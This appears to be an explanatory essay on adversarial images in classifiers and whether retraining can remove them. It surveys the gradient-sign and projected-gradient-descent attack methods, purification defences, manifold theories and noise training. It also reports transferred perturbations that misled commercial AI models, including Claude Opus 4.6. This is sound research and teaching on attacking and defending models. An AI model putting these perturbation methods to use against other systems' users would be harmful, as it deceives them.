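# Whether a change in training can fix adversarial vulnerability when adversarial images lie outside the training distribution

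## Adversarial images and the proposal to train them away

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while people still see the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and reported that they could make such an image from every picture they tried, on every neural network they studied. After a decade of work on defences, networks have become harder to fool, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe them as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

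A common reply to adversarial vulnerability is that adversarial images are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the way to fix it is to change the training. This reply draws a practical conclusion about what a change in training can do from a factual premise about where adversarial images lie, but either could be right without the other.

### Classifiers and training distributions

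A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training pictures, is a grid of 28 × 28 brightness values, or 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 227 × 227 pixels has three values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers. The classifier is a function f from such lists to a fixed set of k labels. A neural network computes this function using many adjustable numbers, called weights. It usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns k scores, one for each label, into k positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these as probabilities. The network chooses the label with the largest number, and that number is its confidence.

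Training fits the network's weights to labelled examples. A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on picture x with correct label y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, learned this way from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

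The training distribution is the source of the training examples and determines their typical statistics. Theory assumes that each example is drawn independently from this source and that the test pictures come from it too. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly, therefore measures performance only on that source. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) points out that machine learning reached human-level scores on several benchmarks around 2013 under this assumption, and that an attacker has no reason to satisfy it. An attacker can submit an out-of-distribution image, one that the training distribution would almost never produce.

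### The smallest change that makes a bus an ostrich

Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to look for adversarial images. They took a picture x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. An exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network, so they instead minimised c·|r| + J(x + r, l). The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network gives more probability to l. They searched over values of the constant c for a solution that the network labelled l.

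The researchers altered a set of correctly labelled photographs to make AlexNet label them "ostrich". The network returned "ostrich, Struthio camelus" for all the altered versions they displayed, which they had picked at random. One of the photographs showed a yellow school bus, as Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning* recounts. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.006508. If this figure is defined as in their digit experiments, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, it equals about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

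Szegedy and colleagues also found that a change computed for one network often fools a different one. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, then altered the test digits until the first network mislabelled all of them. The second network mislabelled 26.2% of the altered digits and the third mislabelled 5.9%, compared with about 2% of unaltered digits. The smallest effective changes therefore transferred to a network with different training data, but only slightly. When they scaled up the changes from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third, while random noise of that size left both below 3%.

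Transfer lets an attacker target a system whose weights are secret. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images perturbed using a set of public CLIP models (networks that match pictures with text) can also mislead commercial AI models. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 received an AI-generated portrait of a woman beside its perturbed copy and answered that they showed different people.

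### Attacks with a budget

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. The procedure that computes the gradient of the loss for the weights can also compute it for the pixels, and so tell, for each pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in the direction that does harm:

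x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

The adversarial image is the original image plus ε times the sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the original. In the best-known example, the network labelled a photograph "panda" with 60% confidence. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, the label changed to "gibbon" with 99% confidence.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that an attacker may make to any pixel value. Much research uses 8/255 of the brightness range. One step seldom makes the best use of a budget, because the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient at each:

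x_(t+1) = Clip( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_t, y)) )

The clipping keeps the result inside the budget. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. With α = 1, Kurakin and colleagues ran ten rounds for this budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label l replaces y with l in the loss and subtracts the step, so that the loss for l falls.

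This repeated attack is now called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) usually started it from a random point inside the budget. They ran it on several test pictures, from 100,000 random starts each, and found that the final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

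Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget. Goodfellow notes that these figures are usually upper bounds, because a better attack may find errors that earlier ones missed.

### Keeping the bus and refusing the static

Classifiers also give high-confidence labels to fooling images, which people cannot recognise as anything. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a network that labelled static "lion" with near certainty. Unlike an altered image of a bus, static has no correct label among those the classifier can choose.

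A good classifier thus has to label a slightly altered image of a school bus "school bus" and give static no label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy say that, for static, a network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class should have all its outputs near zero, and one with a softmax layer should give the classes nearly equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are the closest a plain softmax layer can come to giving no label. Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that such a layer does not allow a model to refuse to make a prediction.

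Refusing to classify the bus is not enough. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article on misconceptions about the subject, Goodfellow grants that refusing an adversarial image is better than mislabelling it. But a spammer still gains something when a filter declines to judge a message, and since the altered pictures do not confuse people, a correct answer must be possible.

Training on adversarial images assumes that a slightly changed picture should keep its original label. Szegedy and colleagues justified this by noting that a change too small to see does not turn an object into a different kind of object. Goodfellow and colleagues add that an image file with 8 bits per value discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to anything smaller. Larger changes need more justification. Researchers cannot have people label every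 attacked picture, so they copy the label of the test picture to all points within ε of it, and Goodfellow recommends making ε as large as it can be without changing the true class. MNIST leaves room for a large ε, since he found that, excluding the 1s, the closest two digits of different classes, a 4 and a 9, differed by 0.76 of the brightness range at the pixel where they differed most. He also calls the exercise a toy game, since a real attacker may ignore ε and put stickers on a stop sign.

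### The out-of-sample argument

In a talk in November 2014, published in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested why a network that labels new photographs well fails on images very close to them. Training uses only n pictures, so the distribution it fits puts weight 1/n on each of those pictures and none anywhere else. With n at about 10⁷, every picture has a big gap around it, and the training objective doesn't reward a network for behaving smoothly inside the gaps. On this view, the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". Shalizi calls the idea a speculative thought.

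The 10⁷ pictures are the YouTube images that Szegedy and colleagues used for one of their networks; AlexNet had 1.3 million. For pictures of 154,587 numbers, 10⁷ is also larger than the dimension of the input space, not far below it as stated in the notes. The argument still holds, because the number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Even if every pixel of an MNIST digit could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, roughly 10²³⁶. Zachary Lipton's KDnuggets article *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* makes the related point about fooling images that recognisable pictures are a minuscule part of all possible ones, so errors elsewhere are unsurprising.

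High test accuracy is no evidence against such gaps. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a classifier that is meant to tell positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost surely irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet it makes errors arbitrarily close to every test case. Adversarial images are probably not scattered among pictures in this way, although Szegedy and colleagues had suggested they might be. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, they found the wrong labels in long unbroken stretches.

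### A classifier of two numbers

Training can leave a region right next to the data where the classifier gives the wrong label. Suppose that a picture consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, and that every picture of the first class lies at (1, 0) and every picture of the second at (−1, 0). A classifier that takes the sign of x1 + 10·x2 computes +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so it labels all the clean pictures correctly. Shifting x2 by −0.11 changes the score of a picture from the first class to 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 and flips its label, although the picture has moved by only about a twentieth of the distance between the classes.

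A classifier that uses only the sign of x1 has the same clean accuracy, and changing x2 cannot affect it. The gradient-sign attack, which moves both numbers by ε, defeats the first classifier when 11ε exceeds 1, so ε just above 0.09 is enough. To defeat the second, ε must exceed 1.

Training cannot select the better of the two, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight on x2 is proportional to x2, which is zero in every training picture. The weight therefore stays at its initial value, such as 10.

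Many researchers think that natural pictures, like the training pictures in this example, lie on a low-dimensional set within all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold. A change that stays on the manifold is on-manifold, and one that leaves it is off-manifold. In the example, the manifold is part of the line x2 = 0, and the harmful shift is perpendicular to it. The point (1, −0.11) is out-of-distribution but very close to a training picture.

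*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) contains a proof that gradient descent on a linear classifier never changes the part of the weights that lies outside the subspace spanned by the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) extends this to networks with one hidden layer of m units, where training adjusts only the first layer of weights. Suppose each picture has d numbers and the data never vary in ℓ of the d directions. At a picture that activates k of the hidden units, the gradient of the output in those ℓ directions is, with high probability, at least √(kℓ / 2md). If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this bound is about 0.35 however large d becomes. The length of a typical picture grows like √d, so the shift needed to flip a label becomes small by comparison. The paper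 proves that such a shift exists when ℓ is large enough relative to m. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust without changing the training pictures.

Real pictures fit these assumptions only roughly. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, hold 95% of the variance. The other directions hold a little variance, so training still acts weakly on their weights. Tanay and Griffin show that in this case a linear classifier's boundary between two classes can tilt along a direction of low variance until it lies very close to the data, with almost no effect on test accuracy. They also dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in a linear score when a picture has enough pixels. They reply that the score itself also grows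 with the number of pixels. When they enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. The attack needed an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

Leftover weights explain why a network is vulnerable better than they explain why the same adversarial images fool other networks. A second network might start with a weight of −10 on x2, and then a shift of −0.11 would do it no harm; only +0.11 would flip the label. Gaps in the data can therefore be at most part of the explanation, because networks that share their mistakes must have something else in common. Goodfellow and colleagues think that networks learn similar weights from different samples of the same source. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

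### What the argument recommends

If adversarial vulnerability comes from gaps in the training data, a natural response is to fill them. Shalizi asks whether networks just need many more than 10⁷ images, and how many a baby has seen by the age of one. He also considers noise training, which adds random noise to the images and keeps their labels. In the two-number example, noise would make x2 differ from zero, so the weight on x2 would begin to receive a gradient. Adversarial training is more targeted. The training program keeps computing new adversarial images against the current network and trains the network on them with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a form of this, and Shalizi wondered whether it only moved the adversarial images elsewhere.

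Nguyen and colleagues describe the corresponding proposal for fooling images, which is to collect them and retrain the network with an extra output, a non-picture class, for inputs such as static that belong to none of the real classes. One could also assign altered buses to this class, or give the classifier a reject option that lets it decline to label an input, but neither would meet the first demand. Nguyen and colleagues expected more from generative classifiers, which model how the pictures in each class are distributed and so can also estimate how likely a picture is. In 2014, no such model could handle pictures as large as ImageNet's.

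## Measuring how far adversarial images lie from the training data

Adversarial images lie close to the training data if distance is measured in pixels. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by the full budget of 8/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one is √3,072, or about 55, so the attack moves the picture at most about 3% of that distance.

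Adversarial images could still lie outside the training distribution under another definition. A page of English with one letter in fifty changed at random is close to the original letter by letter, but hardly any English text looks like it. An altered picture may likewise be very improbable under a good statistical model of pictures. Or it may lie off the data manifold, only a small pixel distance away but in a region that contains no training pictures.

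### Probability under a model of pictures

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested the hypothesis that adversarial images lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution. They proposed that classifiers fail on these images much as a classifier trained on MNIST digits would fail on photographs of house numbers.

To estimate probabilities they trained a PixelCNN, a neural network that goes through a picture value by value and predicts each one from those before it. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these predictions:

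p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(X) divided by the number of values in the image X. A higher figure means a less probable image. CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0.

Song and colleagues then used an attack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale against a CIFAR-10 network that had 92% clean accuracy. The PixelCNN, which had trained only on clean pictures, gave the attacked ones systematically lower probabilities. To turn this into a statistical test, they counted how many of the N training pictures were no more probable than a new picture, and used that count, T, to compute a p-value of (T + 1)/(N + 1). The p-values of clean test pictures were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for pictures from the same source as the training set, but those of attacked pictures were not.

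However, other results in the same paper show that a picture's improbability is a poor guide to whether the network will mislabel it. As a control, Song and colleagues made noisy pictures by adding a random whole number from −8 to 8 to every pixel value. Of 10,000 noisy pictures, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the 10,000 clean ones, yet the network still labelled 87.3% of the noisy pictures correctly. Two attacks that search for very small changes, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, shifted the p-values less than random noise did but cut accuracy to 6% and 0%.

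It is also easy to make an image improbable. An image's probability is the product of the predictions for its 3,072 values, so an increase of only 0.01 bits per dimension makes the image more than a billion times less probable.

Song and colleagues reply that tolerance of noise comes from the design of the network, not the data. They describe a classifier that gives the same label as their network for any picture below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random for the rest. They calculate that it would correctly label about 90.6% of clean pictures but only 11.0% of noisy ones. This doesn't explain why real networks misclassify some improbable pictures but not others.

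If improbability causes the errors, making an attacked picture more probable should remove them. The PixelDefend procedure does this by replacing each pixel value in turn with the most probable one within 16 brightness steps. Under the strongest attack tried, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%. A variant that leaves some pictures unchanged reached 70% when combined with a simple form of adversarial training.

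These attacks did not account for the purification step. Song and colleagues had tried to attack the purifier and the network together, but the gradients vanished in the purifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, that cut the 46% to 9% with the same budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

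An attacker can thus find pictures that the network mislabels even after purification. Either purification doesn't return these pictures to the training distribution, or the network also makes errors inside it. Song and colleagues' measurements don't show which is true, because their purified pictures were still somewhat less probable than clean ones.

### Distance from the manifold

Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making a dataset with a known manifold. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For each attacked letter, they searched for the nearest picture that these transformations could produce from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original picture. The attacked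 letter was therefore about as far from the manifold as it was from the original, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

They found the same with EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They approximated the manifold around each picture by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Many background pixels in such pictures never vary, so any change to them moves the picture off the manifold. The budget was also large, at 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly ten times 8/255.

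Leaving the manifold at nearly a right angle is not specific to adversarial changes, because random noise does the same when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random change to n numbers spreads its squared length about evenly over n directions. If only k of these run along the manifold, the part of the change along the manifold has about √(k/n) of the total length, which is small when k is much smaller than n.

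In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) compared attacks with this baseline. They estimated the manifold's directions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to k numbers and reconstructs it. They also ran attacks that could change a picture only along these directions. The table gives their results.

| Dataset | Numbers per picture (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random change | Total length ÷ on-manifold length, attack | Length of on-manifold attack relative to unrestricted attack |
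|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks were slightly more perpendicular to the manifold than random noise on CIFAR-10, slightly less so on ImageNet and much less so on MNIST. An attack restricted to directions along the manifold had to move the image 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as an unrestricted attack, while one restricted to off-manifold directions had to move it only 1% to 3% farther.

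The last two columns express one result. Very close to an image, a network's scores are nearly linear, so the best attack follows the gradient. If the on-manifold part of the gradient is a fifth as long as the whole gradient, an attack that can use only this part must go five times as far as an unrestricted one. The measured distances fit this rule closely. On all three datasets, off-manifold directions outnumber on-manifold ones by at least 23 to 1, so the distances don't show that the network is much more sensitive to a typical off-manifold direction than to a typical on-manifold one.

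That is still evidence for a form of the premise, because these networks react to directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. Natural pictures differ along the manifold, so a classifier that had learned only from those differences would ignore all other directions, and the ratio for its attacks would be 1.

The measurements depend on a rough estimate of the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder was trained on only two classes, planes and cars, and its reconstructions were on average 7.9 away from the originals, while the average successful attack had a length of about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues therefore took only the manifold's directions from the reconstruction and assumed that they were the same at the original image.

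### Why networks react to off-manifold changes

Training barely constrains a classifier in directions where the data hardly vary, as in the two-number example. Tanay and Griffin calculated how little accuracy a classifier can lose when its boundary tilts along such a direction. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution and have a million times less variance in one direction than in another. If a linear boundary tilts along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81°, only 0.2% of the labels change. The distance from a typical picture to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, so the boundary ends up about six times closer.

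Tanay and Griffin found that a linear classifier tilts in this way when training penalizes large weights too little. The boundary then tilts into low-variance directions to fit a few stray training examples. In other cases even the most accurate linear boundary is tilted, because a low-variance direction helps to tell the classes apart. Straightening that boundary would make the classifier more robust but less accurate.

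Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model for deep networks. In this model, the boundary between two classes starts in an arbitrary position in the space of pictures. Training pushes it towards every picture on the wrong side, and most of the pushes point off the manifold. Within the first few passes through the data, the boundary lies very close to the manifold almost everywhere. Training then makes shallow dents in the boundary, so that it passes just below the pictures of one class and just above those of the other. The dents are easier to make if the network's scores change steeply in directions off the manifold, because the boundary then has to bend only slightly between neighbouring pictures of different classes. This steepness also means that a tiny step off the manifold is enough to flip a label.

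On this account, the space above and below the manifold is full of inputs that the network labels "cat" even though they look nothing like cats. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* also reports that the set of inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the corresponding human concept.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly when they trained small networks on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test pictures to the boundary. This distance was already small before training began. It fell quickly during the first passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further, consistent with the model. They say the main thing they cannot yet explain is why adversarial images transfer between networks.

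*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, whereas Shamir and colleagues think it mainly deepens the dents. Both attribute adversarial vulnerability to the directions that the training pictures constrain least. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* does too, and gives the slow convergence of training in those directions as the reason.

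### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can also make adversarial errors on points that lie within the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. Each data point is drawn at random from one of the spheres, and the classifier has to identify which one. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points.

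They then attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Each adversarial point was as probable under the data distribution as any other point on its sphere, so no density model could have picked out these errors as unusual, and no purifier could have moved them to a more probable place.

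Gilmer and colleagues proved that on this dataset such errors follow from any small error rate, whatever the classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. The way to keep errors as far as possible from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but with n = 500 even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to about 0.10 from the equator. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.7 in a million.

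The result refutes the claim that adversarial errors must lie off the data manifold, but it doesn't show that the adversarial images of a photograph lie on the manifold of photographs. The inner sphere is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, so the only way to leave it is to change the radius, whereas photographs seem to have many more directions off their manifold than along it.

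The theorem's limit doesn't apply to MNIST either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of the digits and is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away on average. A network with the same accuracy on these digits could therefore be much more robust, so something other than the error rate must explain why this one was not.

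Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in pictures. For each class, they trained a generative network that turns a short code into a picture, then attacked the code instead of the pixels. The resulting changes usually made sense to a person. For example, the attack removed the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover. These images were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones. Some were off the true manifold because the generative networks were imperfect, particularly for photographs of faces.

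Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial images are ordinary test errors that an attacker finds by searching instead of by chance. If they are right, most of the failures that make a network with high clean accuracy so easy to fool are not ordinary test errors.

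### What a network can learn from adversarial changes

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also challenges the premise. It argues that an adversarial change often consists of patterns that people do not see but that do predict the label in natural pictures.

Their definitions cover two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker changes each picture, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robustly useful.

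Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class at random and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label. A picture that people saw as a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these altered and relabelled pictures alone.
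5. They tested the new network on the normal test set, with the normal labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. With a reduced version of ImageNet, the new network reached 87.9% and the one trained on the original data reached 96.6%.

The training set looked randomly labelled to a person, so the network must have learned mainly from the small alterations. Visible shapes could have contributed a little, because altering an image of a dog towards "cat" may make it look very slightly more like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind.

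A second version of the experiment rules this out as the main explanation. Ilyas and colleagues gave all pictures of a class the same wrong target instead of choosing targets at random. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn, for example, that dog shapes mean "cat", and would misclassify normal test pictures. The new networks still classified 43.7% of normal test pictures correctly on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

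This also helps explain why adversarial images made for one network fool others, which leftover weights could not explain. Networks trained on different samples from the same source can learn the same faint patterns, and a change that reverses these patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial images.

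They also tried to remove the fragile patterns from the training data. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robust accuracy. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the resulting network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Vulnerability therefore depends on what the training pictures contain as well as on the training method, although making the safer pictures required a robust network.

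Shamir and colleagues have a different explanation of the relabelling experiment, which doesn't require a predictive pattern. In their model, the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the pictures of a second class, such as guacamole. The attack moves the cats down through the boundary and the guacamole up through it, and the experimenter swaps the labels. The second network has to put its boundary just above the lowered cats, now labelled guacamole, and just below the raised guacamole, now labelled cat. That is close to where the first network's boundary was, so an unaltered cat falls on the "cat" side. They say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one by Ilyas and colleagues, and they suggest that fragile features correspond to off-manifold directions.

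Not every adversarial image contains useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial changes that do not transfer to other networks and found that a network could not learn to classify normal pictures from them.

### Useful patterns in improbable combinations

An adversarial image can consist of patterns from the training data and still be out-of-distribution. A calculation based on the normal distributions that Ilyas and colleagues use in their theory shows how. Suppose that a classifier has two independent measurements of each picture, one of its visible shape and one of a faint texture. Shape averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Texture averages +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Each measurement alone misclassifies 2.3% of pictures. The most accurate classifier weights each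 by its class average divided by its variance and takes the sign of

4 × shape + 400 × texture

The classifier misclassifies only 0.23% of images. A typical dog has a score of 4 + 4 = 8. Lowering its texture by slightly more than 0.02 makes the score negative, so the classifier labels it a cat even though its shape is still exactly that of a typical dog.

The altered dog's shape is ordinary for a dog, and its texture is ordinary for a cat. The combination is four standard deviations from the average of either class, so the data would almost never contain it. The change lies along a direction of very low variance, and a density model could flag the combination as improbable. But the classifier's error comes from the large weight it learned on texture, not from a lack of training data. Texture helps it classify normal pictures, so training on more of them would only confirm that weight.

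Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while on-manifold examples improve accuracy on new data. They use this to explain why adversarial training affects different kinds of network differently. In image classifiers, the early layers have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that their activity varies in relatively few independent directions. Attacks therefore produce mostly off-manifold examples, and adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy on new pictures. In encoder-based models, which include many text classifiers, the low-dimensional layers come later. Attacks on the input therefore produce more on-manifold examples, and adversarial training reduces accuracy only slightly but adds little robustness.

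Altinisik and colleagues attacked the encoder-based models at the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension instead of at the input. This made the models significantly more robust, kept their accuracy comparable to that of ordinarily trained models, and cut computing time by 25% to 33%.

Stutz and colleagues had found a similar difference with small images. Adversarial training on their on-manifold images reduced the test error, especially when there were few training images. A network trained on ordinary adversarial images needed about one and a half to two times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training. They attribute this to the network also having to learn to handle noise-like patterns that natural images do not contain.

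The premise holds in a limited sense, because ordinary attacks usually produce images that lie outside the training distribution but very close to a training or test picture. These images differ from the original in directions in which natural pictures vary little. Random noise of the same size also moves a picture outside the distribution but does much less harm, so being outside is not enough to cause an error. The network responds strongly to changes in the harmful directions, either because the training pictures did not constrain it there or because a faint pattern in that direction helps to predict the label. Even an unlimited supply of normal pictures would not remove the second cause. A change in training has to make the network stop relying on such patterns, even though they improve its accuracy on normal pictures.

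## Training on pictures with random noise added

Noise training is the same as ordinary training, except that each time the training program uses a picture, it adds a new random number to each pixel value and keeps the label. The random numbers usually follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of them lie between −σ and σ.

### What noise does to the weights

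In the two-number classifier, training could not change the weight on x2 because x2 was zero in every training picture. Noise makes x2 vary. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 and the correct label, +1 or −1. With noise of size σ on both numbers, the average loss is

(1 − w1)² + σ²(w1² + w2²)

The term with σ² penalises weights that respond to noise. Its gradient shrinks w2 at every step, from 10 towards 0, while w1 settles at 1/(1 + σ²), or 0.99 if σ is 0.1. The classifier ends up using only x1, which is the robust solution.

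Noise can also make a classifier stop relying on a faint pattern that predicts the label. The classifier in the previous section had a weight of 4 on shape and 400 on texture, and a change of about 0.02 in texture changed its classification from dog to cat. Noise with σ = 0.03 hides the difference of only 0.02 in texture between the classes. For noisy pictures, the most accurate weight on texture is 0.01/(0.005² + 0.03²), or about 11, and the attacker now has to change the texture by 0.38. The error rate on clean pictures rises from 0.23% to about 2% because the classifier barely uses texture.

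Each measurement in these examples is a single number, so noise and attack act on it equally, but a real texture extends over many pixels. Suppose the texture measurement is an average over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, each multiplied by a fixed +1 or −1. Independent noise in the pixels mostly cancels out in the average, leaving a standard deviation of 0.03/√3,072, or about 0.0005, so the best weight falls only from 400 to 395. An attacker's changes don't cancel, because the attacker can move every value in the harmful direction. Moving each one by slightly more than 0.02 moves the average by the same amount and still turns the dog into a cat. Reducing the weight to 11 would take a σ of about 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

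### Random and worst-case changes

The same calculation works for any linear score, which multiplies each of the n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Random noise of size σ per pixel shifts the score by an amount that varies around zero with standard deviation

σ‖w‖₂ = σ√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

An attacker who may change each value by ε picks the sign of every change to match the sign of its weight, and shifts the score by

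ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

If all the weights have the same size m, noise typically causes a shift of σm√n and the attack causes a shift of εmn. With ε = σ, the attack's shift is √n times as large, which is 55 times for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 times for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. If only one pixel has a nonzero weight, the two shifts are equal, as in the small examples.

Random noise could produce the attacked picture during training, but in practice it never does. The attack changes all 3,072 of the picture's values in the direction that raises the model's loss. Noise that adds +ε or −ε at random to each value changes only about half of them in that direction, and nearly always between 47% and 53%.

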